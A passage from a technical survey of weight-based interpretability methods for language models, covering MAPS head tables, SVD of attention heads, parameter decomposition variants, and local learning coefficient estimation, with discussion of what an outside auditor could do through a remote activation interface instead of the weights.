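| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Verb to past tense | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Word to first letter | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Country to language | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Product to company | 0.46 | 0.49 |

For most relations, the weights are a good guide to which heads do what. The correlation for last letters drops from 0.67 to 0.36, which suggests that some heads change role with context. What a head writes can change when it is allowed to attend to the rest of the sentence, and an OV table can't represent that. The drops are often larger in the older models. In Pythia 12B, for example, the correlation for name copying falls from 0.86 to 0.57.

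As a second check, Elhelo and Geva removed the 75 heads in Pythia 12B with the highest country-to-capital scores, by setting their outputs to zero at the last token of prompts like "The capital of France is". Accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.00. Removing 75 random heads left it at 0.95, and removing the country-to-capital heads hardly changed accuracy on two unrelated tasks (0.89 before and 0.90 after). This is strong evidence that the scores identify heads the model uses. The experiment does little to test the 15% threshold, because only 31 of the 75 removed heads passed it.

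Results for the Llama models were more mixed. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing 19 heads reduced country-to-capital accuracy from 0.89 to 0.22. But removing 54 English-to-Spanish heads didn't hurt translation (accuracy went from 0.94 to 0.97), and removing 35 noun-to-pronoun heads had no effect. Perhaps other heads or the MLP layers can perform these tasks, or perhaps the scores were wrong.

MAPS can also examine a head without testing for a particular relation. It finds the 30 tokens whose embeddings the head stretches the most, lists the top five outputs for each, and asks GPT-4o whether there's a pattern. Across 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, GPT-4o described a pattern for 62%. Few people would have thought to test for some of these patterns, such as mapping each unit of time to the next longest (day to month, month to year, year to decade). In a human check, GPT-4o was right about whether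 there was a pattern 80% of the time.

### Splitting a head into directions

Heads often do several jobs, and one table mixes them together. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is one way to separate them. It splits any matrix into a sum of pieces, each of which reads one direction, multiplies by a strength (the singular value), and writes one direction. The read directions are all at right angles to each other, as are the write directions. The toy head has a single piece, which reads along (1, 1) and writes along (1, 2) with a strength of √10, or about 3.2. A head of width 64 has up to 64 pieces.

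Applying SVD to a QK product splits the attention score into a sum of terms. Each term is the product of a strength, the amount of one direction in the current token's vector, and the amount of a paired direction in the earlier token's vector. If a head attends to a token for two reasons, those reasons may show up as separate terms.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) decomposed every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 Small this way. They gave each direction a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its strength, and trained the masks to keep the model's predictions the same while using as few directions as possible. On IOI, about 9% of the directions were enough for 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model, and the exact-match score was 0.77. On a task where the model has to continue with a larger number, they kept about 5% of the directions and the exact-match score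 was only 0.33, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that pruning had minimal impact.

They also looked inside one head that is important for IOI, the one usually labelled 9.6. One of its directions separates names from actions, with positive values for "Jerry" and "Mary" and negative ones for "went" and "gave". Another responds to names in general, often more strongly at the first mention, and a third responds almost entirely to the first token in the text. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that singular directions line up with real functions. SVD forces the directions to be at right angles, and a model has no obligation to organise itself that way. (The next section covers methods that split weights without this restriction.)

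*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* by Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) uses SVD to explain why a head attended to a particular token in a particular prompt. Their method, ACC++, runs the model once and splits the residual stream into contributions from each earlier head and MLP layer. It measures how much each contribution adds along each singular direction of the QK product, then removes the most important ones until the attention share drops below a threshold. It repeats this for the components that made those contributions, tracing a circuit back through the model. For IOI prompts in Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit had 87 nodes, compared with 688 for the previous version of the method.

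With rotary position encoding, an attention head has a different QK matrix for each distance between tokens. Applying the rotation to the token vectors first gives each head a single matrix to decompose, which makes SVD much more convenient. The vectors then depend on position, so calculating them requires knowing where the tokens are.

Franco and colleagues then had a language model describe what each direction carried, based on text where it was most active, and tested whether the descriptions picked out those examples better than random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The share was lowest in Gemma, the largest of the three, which isn't encouraging for using the method on much bigger models, though three models from different families can't establish a trend.

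Both studies get their directions from the weights, but they also run the model on text to produce the masks and descriptions.

### Could activations give the same tables?

The nearest existing test is the comparison in the MAPS table where the head attends only to the last token. Elhelo and Geva avoided single-token prompts because models often give the first token in a text a lot of attention regardless of what it is. With attention fixed on the last token, scores from the weights correlated with scores from the outputs at 0.71 to 0.95 for most relations in Llama-3.1 8B. So someone who could see each head's output, control its attention, and convert the output to logits would usually pick out much the same heads as someone reading the weights. But these correlations compare scores for whole heads, so they don't show that any row of the table matches entry by entry.

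Where the OV table and the recorded activations disagree, the activations may well be the better guide. The table is computed as if the head's input were an embedding, perhaps after one MLP layer. The recorded output comes from the head's actual input, including everything that earlier layers added. For a head in the first layer, the two should agree exactly once you account for biases and normalisation, because its only input is the embedding.

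If the interface also let the user write any vector into a head's input, the few thousand calls described in the previous section would reproduce the OV table exactly for any layer. The QK table has 2.5 billion entries, but 50,000 queries and 50,000 keys are enough to calculate all of them. Attention shares would also be enough, because the logarithm of the ratio of two shares is the difference between their scores. An interface could therefore replace the weights here, but it would have to reveal both products.

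What the weights offer is coverage. The study of IOI in GPT-2 Small found the heads that matter for one kind of sentence. MAPS checked every head and found 25 with similar functions that earlier analyses hadn't recognised, plus 46 in GPT-2 Medium. Running the model then supported this. Among the name-copying heads that the IOI study hadn't classified, scores from the weights and from the outputs had a correlation of 0.94. These heads had been there all along, but nobody had run prompts that would draw attention to them. (MAPS also missed two heads that the IOI study had found, so it isn't strictly better.)

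An outsider with a good enough activation interface could also have searched the whole vocabulary. The larger gap is in behaviour that depends on more than one token. An OV table has a row for "France" but none for "this text is a legal contract" or "the user seems to be lying", and a head in a late layer might respond to either. The head's matrices determine its response to any vector, but someone has to run the model on a legal contract to find out which vector represents one.

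## Splitting a model's weights into parts that do separate jobs

A model doesn't have to divide its work by attention head or singular direction, and several heads can share one job. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find better parts by training them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025).

Braun and colleagues treat all of a model's weights as one long vector and look for a set of vectors, the parameter components, that add up to it. Each component should capture one mechanism. For example, a model's knowledge that the sky is blue might involve many neurons in several layers, but they argue that a single vector in weight space could still hold it. Removing that vector should change the output only when the model uses the fact.

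The components should meet three conditions:

- They add up to the original weights.
- On any given input, a few of them are enough to reproduce the model's output.
- Each one is simple, meaning that it involves few layers and few directions.

A decomposition can easily meet two of these conditions and fail the third. Treating the whole model as a single component meets the first two, but that component isn't simple. Individual weights are as simple as components can be, but the model needs a huge number of them for every input.

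### One matrix, two ways to split it

The small layer from the first section, with weights 2 and −1 in the top row and 0 and 3 in the bottom row, shows why this is hard. The simplest kind of part is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction and writes one direction, and the layer can be written as a sum of two such matrices in many ways. For example, splitting it by column puts the 2 in one part and the −1 and 3 in the other, while splitting it by row puts the 2 and −1 in one part and the 3 in the other.

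| Input | What the two column parts write | What the two row parts write |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) and (0, 0) | (2, 0) and (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) and (−1, 3) | (−1, 0) and (0, 3) |
| (1, 2) | (2, 0) and (−2, 6) | (0, 0) and (0, 6) |

The column split is better if the layer only receives the first two inputs, and the row split is better if it only receives the first and third, because in each case every input needs just one part. Singular value decomposition gives another split, which needs both parts for all three inputs.

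So the best decomposition depends on both the weights and the inputs the model receives, which is why all the methods below run the model on many inputs.

### From attributions to random masks

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, split a model's weights into components that each had as many parameters as the whole model. For each input, it used gradients with respect to the weights to estimate how much each component mattered. It then ran the model with only the top few components and trained them to reproduce the original output. Two other losses trained the components to sum to the original weights and to be simple. The method recovered the known mechanisms with small errors in three toy models, one from earlier research and two new.

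In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, listed three problems with this method and changed it to fix them.

The first was memory, since a hundred components take up as much space as a hundred copies of the model. The new method splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 has about 2.4 million weights, but a rank-one piece of it takes only 3,840 numbers. The drawback is that a mechanism spanning several matrices is now split into several pieces, which someone has to group afterwards.

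The second problem was that the researcher had to choose in advance how many components to keep per input, and the method worked only for a narrow range of choices. The third was that gradient attributions are often poor estimates of what would happen if you removed something. (The previous section described one such failure, where a head's attention is so concentrated that its gradients almost vanish.)

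The stochastic method deals with both by testing removal directly. A small trained function predicts each subcomponent's causal importance on each input, from 0 (removing it makes no difference) to 1 (the model needs all of it). The method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, runs the altered model, and trains the subcomponents and the function together to keep the output the same. A further loss pushes the importances towards zero, so only subcomponents that the model uses should keep high values.

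This worked on the same toy models and on two harder ones. But random masks were too weak a test for language models, because they rarely come close to the worst case. Suppose a decomposition of the small layer includes two useless extra parts, one that adds five times the second input to the first output and one that subtracts the same amount. On the input (1, 2), these contribute +10 and −10, so removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the output by 10. With 100 such pairs, the errors from random masks largely cancel, leaving a total of around 40, while the worst masks produce an error of 1,000.

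### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added a search for the worst masks in a paper dated April 2026. The method repeats these steps:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of C subcomponents plus a remainder: W = U₁V₁ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ. V is the direction a subcomponent reads and U is the direction it writes. C can be larger than the number of rows or columns, since a model may pack more mechanisms into a matrix than it has dimensions. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact.
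2. Run the original model on some text, and pass the activations that enter each matrix to a second network, the causal importance function. For each subcomponent at each token position, this network outputs an importance g between 0 and 1. The remainder always has an importance of 0.
3. For each subcomponent and remainder, pick a number r between 0 and 1 and calculate a mask m = g + (1 − g)r. If g is 1, the mask has to be 1. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1.
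4. Multiply every subcomponent and remainder by its mask and run the model again with the resulting weights, which can be different at each token position.
5. Measure how far the new output probabilities are from the original ones, using KL divergence (zero when the two are identical), and update the subcomponents and the importance function to reduce the difference.

On the input (1, 2), the first row part of the small layer can have an importance of 0, because the output is (0, 6) whatever its mask is. Both column parts need an importance of 1, because halving the first one, for instance, would change the output to (−1, 6).

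The method chooses r in two ways. One is at random, as before. The other is gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts r in whichever direction makes the output worse. Each gives one of the five terms in the training loss:

| Loss term | What it penalises | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the worst masks found | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | 0.5 |
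| Importance minimality | High importances | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important too often | 0.0001 |
| Remainder size | The average squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The importance minimality term sums gᵖ over all subcomponents and averages the total over token positions. The power p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so by the end the term is closer to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance.

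Another weakness is that one rank-one matrix can combine two unrelated mechanisms. Splitting it doesn't reduce the importance minimality loss, because one half or the other is still important whenever the combined piece was. The frequency term fixes this by multiplying each gᵖ by log₂(1 + s), where s is the total of gᵖ for that subcomponent across the batch. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 at eight positions contributes 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25, before averaging. Two subcomponents with an importance of 1 at four positions each together contribute 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 19, so splitting lowers the loss.

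Every combination of unimportant subcomponents must be removable, because otherwise a decomposition could pass the test without reflecting how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that has a separate component for each text in the training data, built to give the right output on that text and marked as unimportant on all others. One last component makes the total equal the model's weights. This decomposition is a lookup table, but it passes perfectly if the test always switches off all the unimportant components together. It fails when some of them are left on.

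The search for bad masks can also be too strong. A model may have many inactive mechanisms that each add a little noise to the output, and normally the noise cancels out. If the search removes only the mechanisms whose noise is negative, the remaining noise adds up to a large error, even though nothing is wrong with the decomposition. To make such errors harder to produce, Bushnaq and colleagues keep the same r values as the training text changes, so the search has to find flaws that affect many texts. When they evaluate a decomposition, they search for new masks shared across all texts in a batch.

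### What it found in a small language model

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained themselves. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters, and left out the embedding and unembedding. Of the initial 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 ended with an average importance above one in a million. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at each token position.

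How well these parts reproduce the model depends on how you mask them. The table below gives the loss on new text, where lower is better. It also gives what Bushnaq and colleagues call the pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of the original training run the model needed to reach that loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
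| All subcomponents, no remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The fourth row corresponds to the 205 subcomponents, so an explanation using those parts describes a model about as good as the original was 12% of the way through training. That's a big loss, though other methods may do no better. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues found was 10%, for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses activations as a few active features). They warn that this comparison assumes both original models used their training compute about equally well.

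The adversarial results are worse. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for bad masks, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160, and 40 after 320. A model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8, so some ways of removing supposedly unimportant parts leave the model far worse than guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much better robustness is possible, but they don't know how much robustness a good decomposition needs.

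Even so, the adversarial masks revealed an error that a simpler test missed. After an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at "v" reduces this to 0.015, so they matter for the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same subcomponents from the circuit they had extracted for this prediction. The probability fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks on the rest of the model, but stayed at about 1 with the importances used as masks, which would have wrongly suggested that these subcomponents did nothing.

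The decomposition is most useful in the attention layers, where its subcomponents aren't tied to individual heads. In the second layer, the query matrix has 15 live subcomponents and the key matrix has 48, and most of them have weights in all six heads. Since a head's QK circuit is the product of its query and key matrices, it can be written as a sum of terms, one for each pair of query and key subcomponents. One pair makes the model attend to recent tokens. Removing its contribution eliminated this attention from every head that had a substantial amount of it. Someone studying one head at a time would probably have labelled a single head the "previous token head" and missed the others.

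Oddly, the importance function is much larger than the model it helps explain. It's a transformer with eight layers and a width of 2,048, and it uses later tokens in the text. Judging by its dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the model. Researchers can read the subcomponents without understanding this network, but they have to trust its estimates of which ones matter.

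### Are these parts better than transcoders?

The main alternative to parameter decomposition is the transcoder, a wide network trained to imitate an MLP layer using only a few active units at a time. A per-layer transcoder imitates one layer, while a unit in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several. Both kinds are trained on activations and learn new functions, whereas parameter decomposition divides up the model's existing weights.

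Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their model at once and measured how much the loss rose. For a given number of active parts, their decomposition raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder did. This held whether they counted parts per matrix, per MLP layer, or by the number of parameters involved.

This comparison favours parameter decomposition, because the decomposition is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders on the final output too, the advantage disappeared. The best per-layer transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, while the decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42.

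However, those transcoders did well only under their training conditions, in which each one received the original model's activations. When each received activations containing the errors of the transcoders before it, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. The decomposition stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 either way. This suggests that the transcoders had learned to produce the right output in some way other than imitating each layer. A researcher who only wants a compact stand-in for the model might still prefer them.

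Another known problem with transcoders is feature splitting, where making the transcoder larger breaks one general feature into several narrow ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave their method between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, it always used about 6,500 to 7,000 of them. The number of live transcoder units, however, grew almost in proportion to the number available. This is good evidence that the decomposition doesn't split features just because more subcomponents are available.

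A second test is less convincing. For 57% of the units in a small per-layer transcoder, a larger one had more than one unit with a similar output direction, compared with 2.7% for the decomposition. But the decomposition doesn't produce very similar parts even when it is repeated at the same size. Between runs with different random starting points, the average similarity between a subcomponent's write direction and its closest match was 0.48, and the test required more than 0.5 to count as a match. Many subcomponents would therefore have had no match, let alone two.

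That low similarity is itself a problem. Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 on the same measure. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, two auditors could decompose the same model into different lists of parts without either making a mistake.

### Editing one part by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, researchers should be able to change that job without retraining the model. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but mostly not to colons elsewhere. They kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the logit for "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

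The manual edit was compared with LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on tokens near the emoticon, but more on other text. A LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on both.

The case for manual editing is that it needs no examples and you can see what it changes. LoRA needs training examples, and Bushnaq and colleagues used the subcomponent to find them. They say they cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. It's unclear how often anything more important, such as a tendency to deceive, would be separated this neatly.

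### Using activations to reach larger models

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai presented a variant called activation-supported parameter decomposition in *Weights Read and Write Features*. It still looks for rank-one parts, but ties each one to a feature in the model's activations. They describe the method as scalable and report results on Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters.

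An encoder reads the residual stream and turns on about 32 features per token. Each feature switches on one weight component, which has its own read and write directions. One loss trains the active components to reproduce the weight matrix's output, and another trains the features to reproduce the residual stream. Cao and colleagues drop the requirement that the components add up to the original weights, and they don't test what happens when unimportant components are removed. The training signal comes from the matrix itself, so it doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

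They tested this on one matrix in each of three models. To measure how interpretable the parts were, they showed a language model four pieces of text on which one part was active and a fifth on which a different part was active, then asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-supported decomposition | 68% | 62% | 57% |
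| Transcoder treated as a weight decomposition | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Adversarial decomposition | 37% | 20% | 22% |

The adversarial method does no better than guessing on Gemma and barely better on Qwen, but these results may understate how well it can work. Cao and colleagues trained it themselves and used the same loss coefficients for all three models. Bushnaq and colleagues had warned that the importance coefficient is one of the most sensitive settings and often needs tuning for each new model. However, Cao and colleagues also tried adjusting the pressure towards sparsity automatically, and report that this didn't change their conclusions.

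They also tested edits by deleting the components linked to a chosen feature in the matrix's output. On Qwen, deleting the components for one feature was 6.7 times as well targeted as deleting the same number at random, whereas the adversarial method's components were no better than random ones. But the targeting was still poor, since by their measure the change outside the chosen feature was about 19 times the change in the feature itself.

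The claim about scale needs qualifying, because one matrix is a small fraction of Qwen-3-8B. Cao and colleagues decomposed only GPT-2 Small throughout, splitting all 72 of its attention and MLP matrices into 442,368 components. They found components that matched several known steps in the indirect object identification circuit described in the previous section. For example, deleting one pair of query and key components in head 8.6 largely suppressed the attention pattern that the earlier study had linked to that head. The method found these components without any labels for the circuit, which is a good sign, but GPT-2 Small is also the model where researchers would most easily recognise them.

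### What a remote service would have to accept and return

Adversarial decomposition looks like a method that can't do without the weights, since it keeps running the model with altered ones. Suppose a researcher stores the subcomponents and the importance function, and the developer stores the model. For each batch of text, the service would have to accept:

- the text itself
- the read and write directions of every subcomponent
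- a mask for every subcomponent and remainder at every token position.

It would then have to return:

- the activations entering each matrix in the original model, which the importance function needs
- the KL divergence between the original and masked outputs
- the gradient of that divergence with respect to every mask, for the adversarial search and for training the importance function
- the gradients of that divergence and of the remainder loss with respect to the read and write directions.

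The last item reveals the weights. The gradient of the remainder loss with respect to the write directions U is −(2/N)(W − UVᵀ)V, where N is the number of weights being decomposed. If the researcher sets every write direction to zero and uses basis vectors as the read directions, the service returns W multiplied by −2/N. For the small layer, N is 4, so the service would return minus half the original matrix, with −1 and 0.5 in the top row and 0 and −1.5 in the bottom row. With the numbers of subcomponents that Bushnaq and colleagues used, one or two calls would recover any of their matrices.

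The method could also work through an activation interface if the researcher corrected each matrix's output instead of changing its weights, as the second section described. If a matrix has input x and normal output y, its output with masked weights is m_Δ y + Σ(m_c − m_Δ)U_c(V_c·x), where m_Δ and m_c are the masks for the remainder and subcomponent c. The backward pass works similarly if the service returns gradients with respect to activations and lets the researcher change those too. But such an interface exposes every matrix's input and output, and therefore the weights.

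It would also be very slow. To decompose a model with only 67 million parameters, Bushnaq and colleagues trained for 400,000 steps, each with at least four masked runs, for a total of at least 1.6 million runs. With 64 texts of 512 tokens in a batch, a single run can need up to 1.3 billion masks. They suggest decomposing only the parts relevant to a particular set of texts, which might take much less compute, but they haven't tried it.

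It makes more sense for the developer to run the whole job. The service would accept the text, the number of subcomponents per matrix, the design of the importance function, the loss coefficients and the learning rates. It would return the losses, the results of the adversarial search, and examples of text on which each subcomponent was important. It could also remove subcomponents that researchers specify by number and return the model's new output. Researchers would probably need several attempts, since the importance coefficient and the learning rates usually take a lot of tuning.

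Returning the subcomponents' read and write directions would make the service give up most of the secrecy, because together they're nearly a copy of the decomposed matrices, as the loss of 2.72 without any remainder shows. Withholding them would prevent users from designing an edit like the emoticon one by hand, although the developer could offer to redirect a numbered subcomponent towards a chosen token.

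Cao and colleagues' variant requires much less access. Its losses use only the residual stream and the matrix's input and output, so a researcher could train it entirely on recorded activations, without altering the weights or getting gradients from the model. Deleting a component takes only a correction to the matrix's output. For this method, an activation interface can therefore replace access to the weights. But Cao and colleagues trained on 2 billion tokens, and a researcher could recover the matrix from a tiny fraction of that data.

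## Measuring the loss around a trained model by sampling its weights

Parameter decomposition changes chosen parts of a model's weights. A cruder experiment makes small random changes to all the weights and measures how much the loss rises on average. If most of these changes barely raise the loss, the model needs much less precision in its weights than their number suggests.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) turned this idea into a measure of a trained model's complexity. The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can produce the same function.

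### Two losses with one weight

Suppose training has reached weights w* where no small change lowers the loss. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at w* shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes with an additional factor involving the logarithm of ε. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). When the LLC is low, the volume shrinks more slowly, so a relatively large set of weights remains even when ε is small.

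If a model has one weight w and its loss is w², the loss is below ε whenever w is between −√ε and √ε. The length of this interval is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval's length is proportional to ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. Dividing ε by 10,000 makes the first interval 100 times shorter and the second 10 times shorter. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds 0 to the LLC.

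When the loss rises quadratically in every direction, as classical statistics assumes, a model with d weights has an LLC of d/2. A neural network's LLC can be much lower, partly because a change in one weight can cancel the effect of a change in another. For example, the loss (u + v)² depends on two weights but has an LLC of 1/2, because raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

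The usual way to describe how a loss curves is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. If the loss is w², its second derivative is 2. If the loss is w⁴, its second derivative is 12w², which is zero at the trained weight w = 0. The gradient is also zero there, so both values are the same as for a loss that doesn't depend on w. To tell these two losses apart, you have to calculate higher derivatives or measure the loss away from w = 0.

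### The estimator

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a billion dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample weights near w* and calculate

LLC estimate = nβ × (average of L(w) over the sampled weights − L(w*)).

Here L(w) is the average loss on n examples when the model has weights w. The inverse temperature β is a positive number that sets how strongly the sampling favours weights with a low loss. The probability of sampling w is proportional to

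exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where ‖w − w*‖² is the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. The first term makes weights with a high loss unlikely, and the second makes distant weights unlikely. The localisation strength γ sets how strongly the second term pulls samples back to w*.

The formula gives the right answers for both one-weight losses if γ is zero. When the loss is w², its average over the samples is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. When the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. Because β cancels out, any value works in principle, although the theoretically recommended value is β = 1/log n.

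To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is like ordinary training with added noise. It starts at w* and repeats the update

w ← w + (s/2)[−nβ g + γ(w* − w)] + noise.

The step size is s, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, calculated at the current w on a small random batch of data. The noise is a separate random number for each weight, with mean zero and variance s. The gradient term pushes the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise keeps them moving.

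For example, take the loss w² with w* = 0, nβ = 100, γ = 1 and s = 0.001. If w is 0.1, the gradient is 0.2 and the bracket equals −20 − 0.1 = −20.1. The step therefore lowers w by about 0.01 and adds random noise, typically of size about 0.03.

### Choosing the settings

The step size matters most. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, derive a formula for the average result of SGLD on a quadratic loss with exact gradients. Applied to the example above, where the correct answer is just under 0.50, it gives these averages over the first 200 steps:

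| Step size | Average LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 0.38 |
| 0.001 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | keeps growing with more steps |

If the steps are too small, the weight hasn't had time to spread out. If they are too large, it overshoots. Nothing about the number 0.09 or 1.00 on its own would tell you that it's wrong, so the procedure needs checks:

1. Choose the data and calculate L(w*) on it.
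2. Choose nβ and γ. If runs go badly wrong, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10.
3. Choose a step size using the acceptance probability, which measures how often a stricter sampler would have accepted SGLD's steps. Lau and colleagues aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95.
4. Run several chains, which are independent runs that all start at w*, and record the loss at every step.
5. Plot the losses. They rise at first as the weights spread out. Discard this period, called burn-in, and continue until the curve is flat.
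6. Average the remaining losses, subtract L(w*) and multiply by nβ.
7. Repeat with different random numbers and slightly different settings to see how much the estimate changes.

If the acceptance probability is too low, the step size should be smaller. Lau and colleagues say to increase it, but this looks like a mistake, because they also explain that large steps cause numerical errors.

A run has obviously failed if the losses grow until the computer can't represent them. A loss curve that still slopes gently upwards is easier to miss, and can mean the estimate is much too low. Widely different results between chains are another bad sign.

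A negative estimate means that the sampler reached weights with a lower loss than w*, usually because training hadn't reached a minimum. Even a small gap can cause this. Suppose the loss is (w − 0.2)²/2 and w* = 0, where the loss is only 0.02 above its minimum. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, the estimate is about −1.5. A larger γ would keep the samples closer to w*, but if it's too large, the samples reflect the pull towards w* rather than the shape of the loss.

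### Why estimates from different papers aren't comparable

Researchers have used very different settings. The first four rows below come from Lau and colleagues. The last comes from *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), which studied Pythia, a family of open language models released with checkpoints from throughout training.

| Model | Localisation strength γ | Sampling |
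|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks, up to 100 million weights | 1 | 10,000 to 50,000 steps, last 10% used |
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 2,000 to 3,000 steps, last 10% used |
| Digit classifier, 1.9 million weights | 100 | 4 chains of 400 steps |
| Attention-only language model, 3.4 million weights | 100 | 20 chains of 200 steps |
| Pythia, up to 6.9 billion weights | 300 | 4 chains of 200 steps (100 steps from 1 billion weights up) |

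Even the same γ can mean different things in different papers. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) write the sampling distribution with γ where Lau and colleagues have γ/2, which would make the pull twice as strong. But Furman and Lau's update rule matches the γ/2 version, so comparing update rules is safer than comparing the written distributions.

The effect of γ depends on its size relative to nβ. For the loss w², the estimator gives nβ/(2nβ + γ), while the true value is 1/2. The largest deep linear networks had an nβ of about 72,000 and a γ of 1, so the estimate would be 0.50. Pythia had an nβ of 30 and a γ of 300, so it would be 0.08. For the loss w⁴, the Pythia settings would give about 0.001 instead of 0.25. The estimates for the two losses would then differ by a factor of about 80, although the true values differ by a factor of 2.

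Strong localisation therefore makes the estimator sensitive mainly to steep directions. This weakens the main reason for preferring it to the Hessian, which was that it could detect directions in which the loss grows like w⁴.

Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They found the recommended β too small for stable estimates and chose their own value, although they know that changing β changes the results. They therefore use the same settings for every checkpoint of a model and compare estimates only between those checkpoints. This is sensible, but it assumes that the errors stay about the same as the model trains.

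### Checks against known answers

Mathematicians have worked out the exact learning coefficient for very few kinds of neural network. The most realistic are deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one weight matrix after another with no nonlinear function in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but that matrix can be factored in many ways, so the network's loss has a complicated shape.

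Lau and colleagues generated hundreds of these networks at random, the largest with up to 40 hidden layers and about 100 million weights. Their estimates closely matched the theoretical values, and the match was still good when they trained the networks first and sampled around the trained weights, as one has to do in practice. They tuned the settings separately for each size of network, and a few runs failed because the weights diverged.

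In this test, the theory gives the lowest LLC among all the best possible settings of the weights, but the experiments measured the LLC at one randomly chosen from those settings. Lau and colleagues don't expect the two values to differ much but can't rule it out.

A second test compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step and corrects its numerical errors. On a small ReLU network, the two gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This agreement is reassuring because the mathematical guarantees for SGLD depend on conditions, such as long chains and shrinking steps, that don't always hold for neural networks.

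Nobody knows the true LLC of an ordinary network, so researchers can only check whether the estimates change as expected. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (how much each training step continues the last one). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower LLC estimates and higher accuracy on new images. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it couldn't have shown this difference.

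### The link to compression

A model whose loss stays low over a large region of weights should be easy to compress, because its weights don't have to be exact. Urdshals and colleagues worked out that if rounding may raise the loss by at most ε, each weight needs roughly (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits, where λ is the LLC and d is the number of weights. A model with a higher LLC should therefore need finer rounding.

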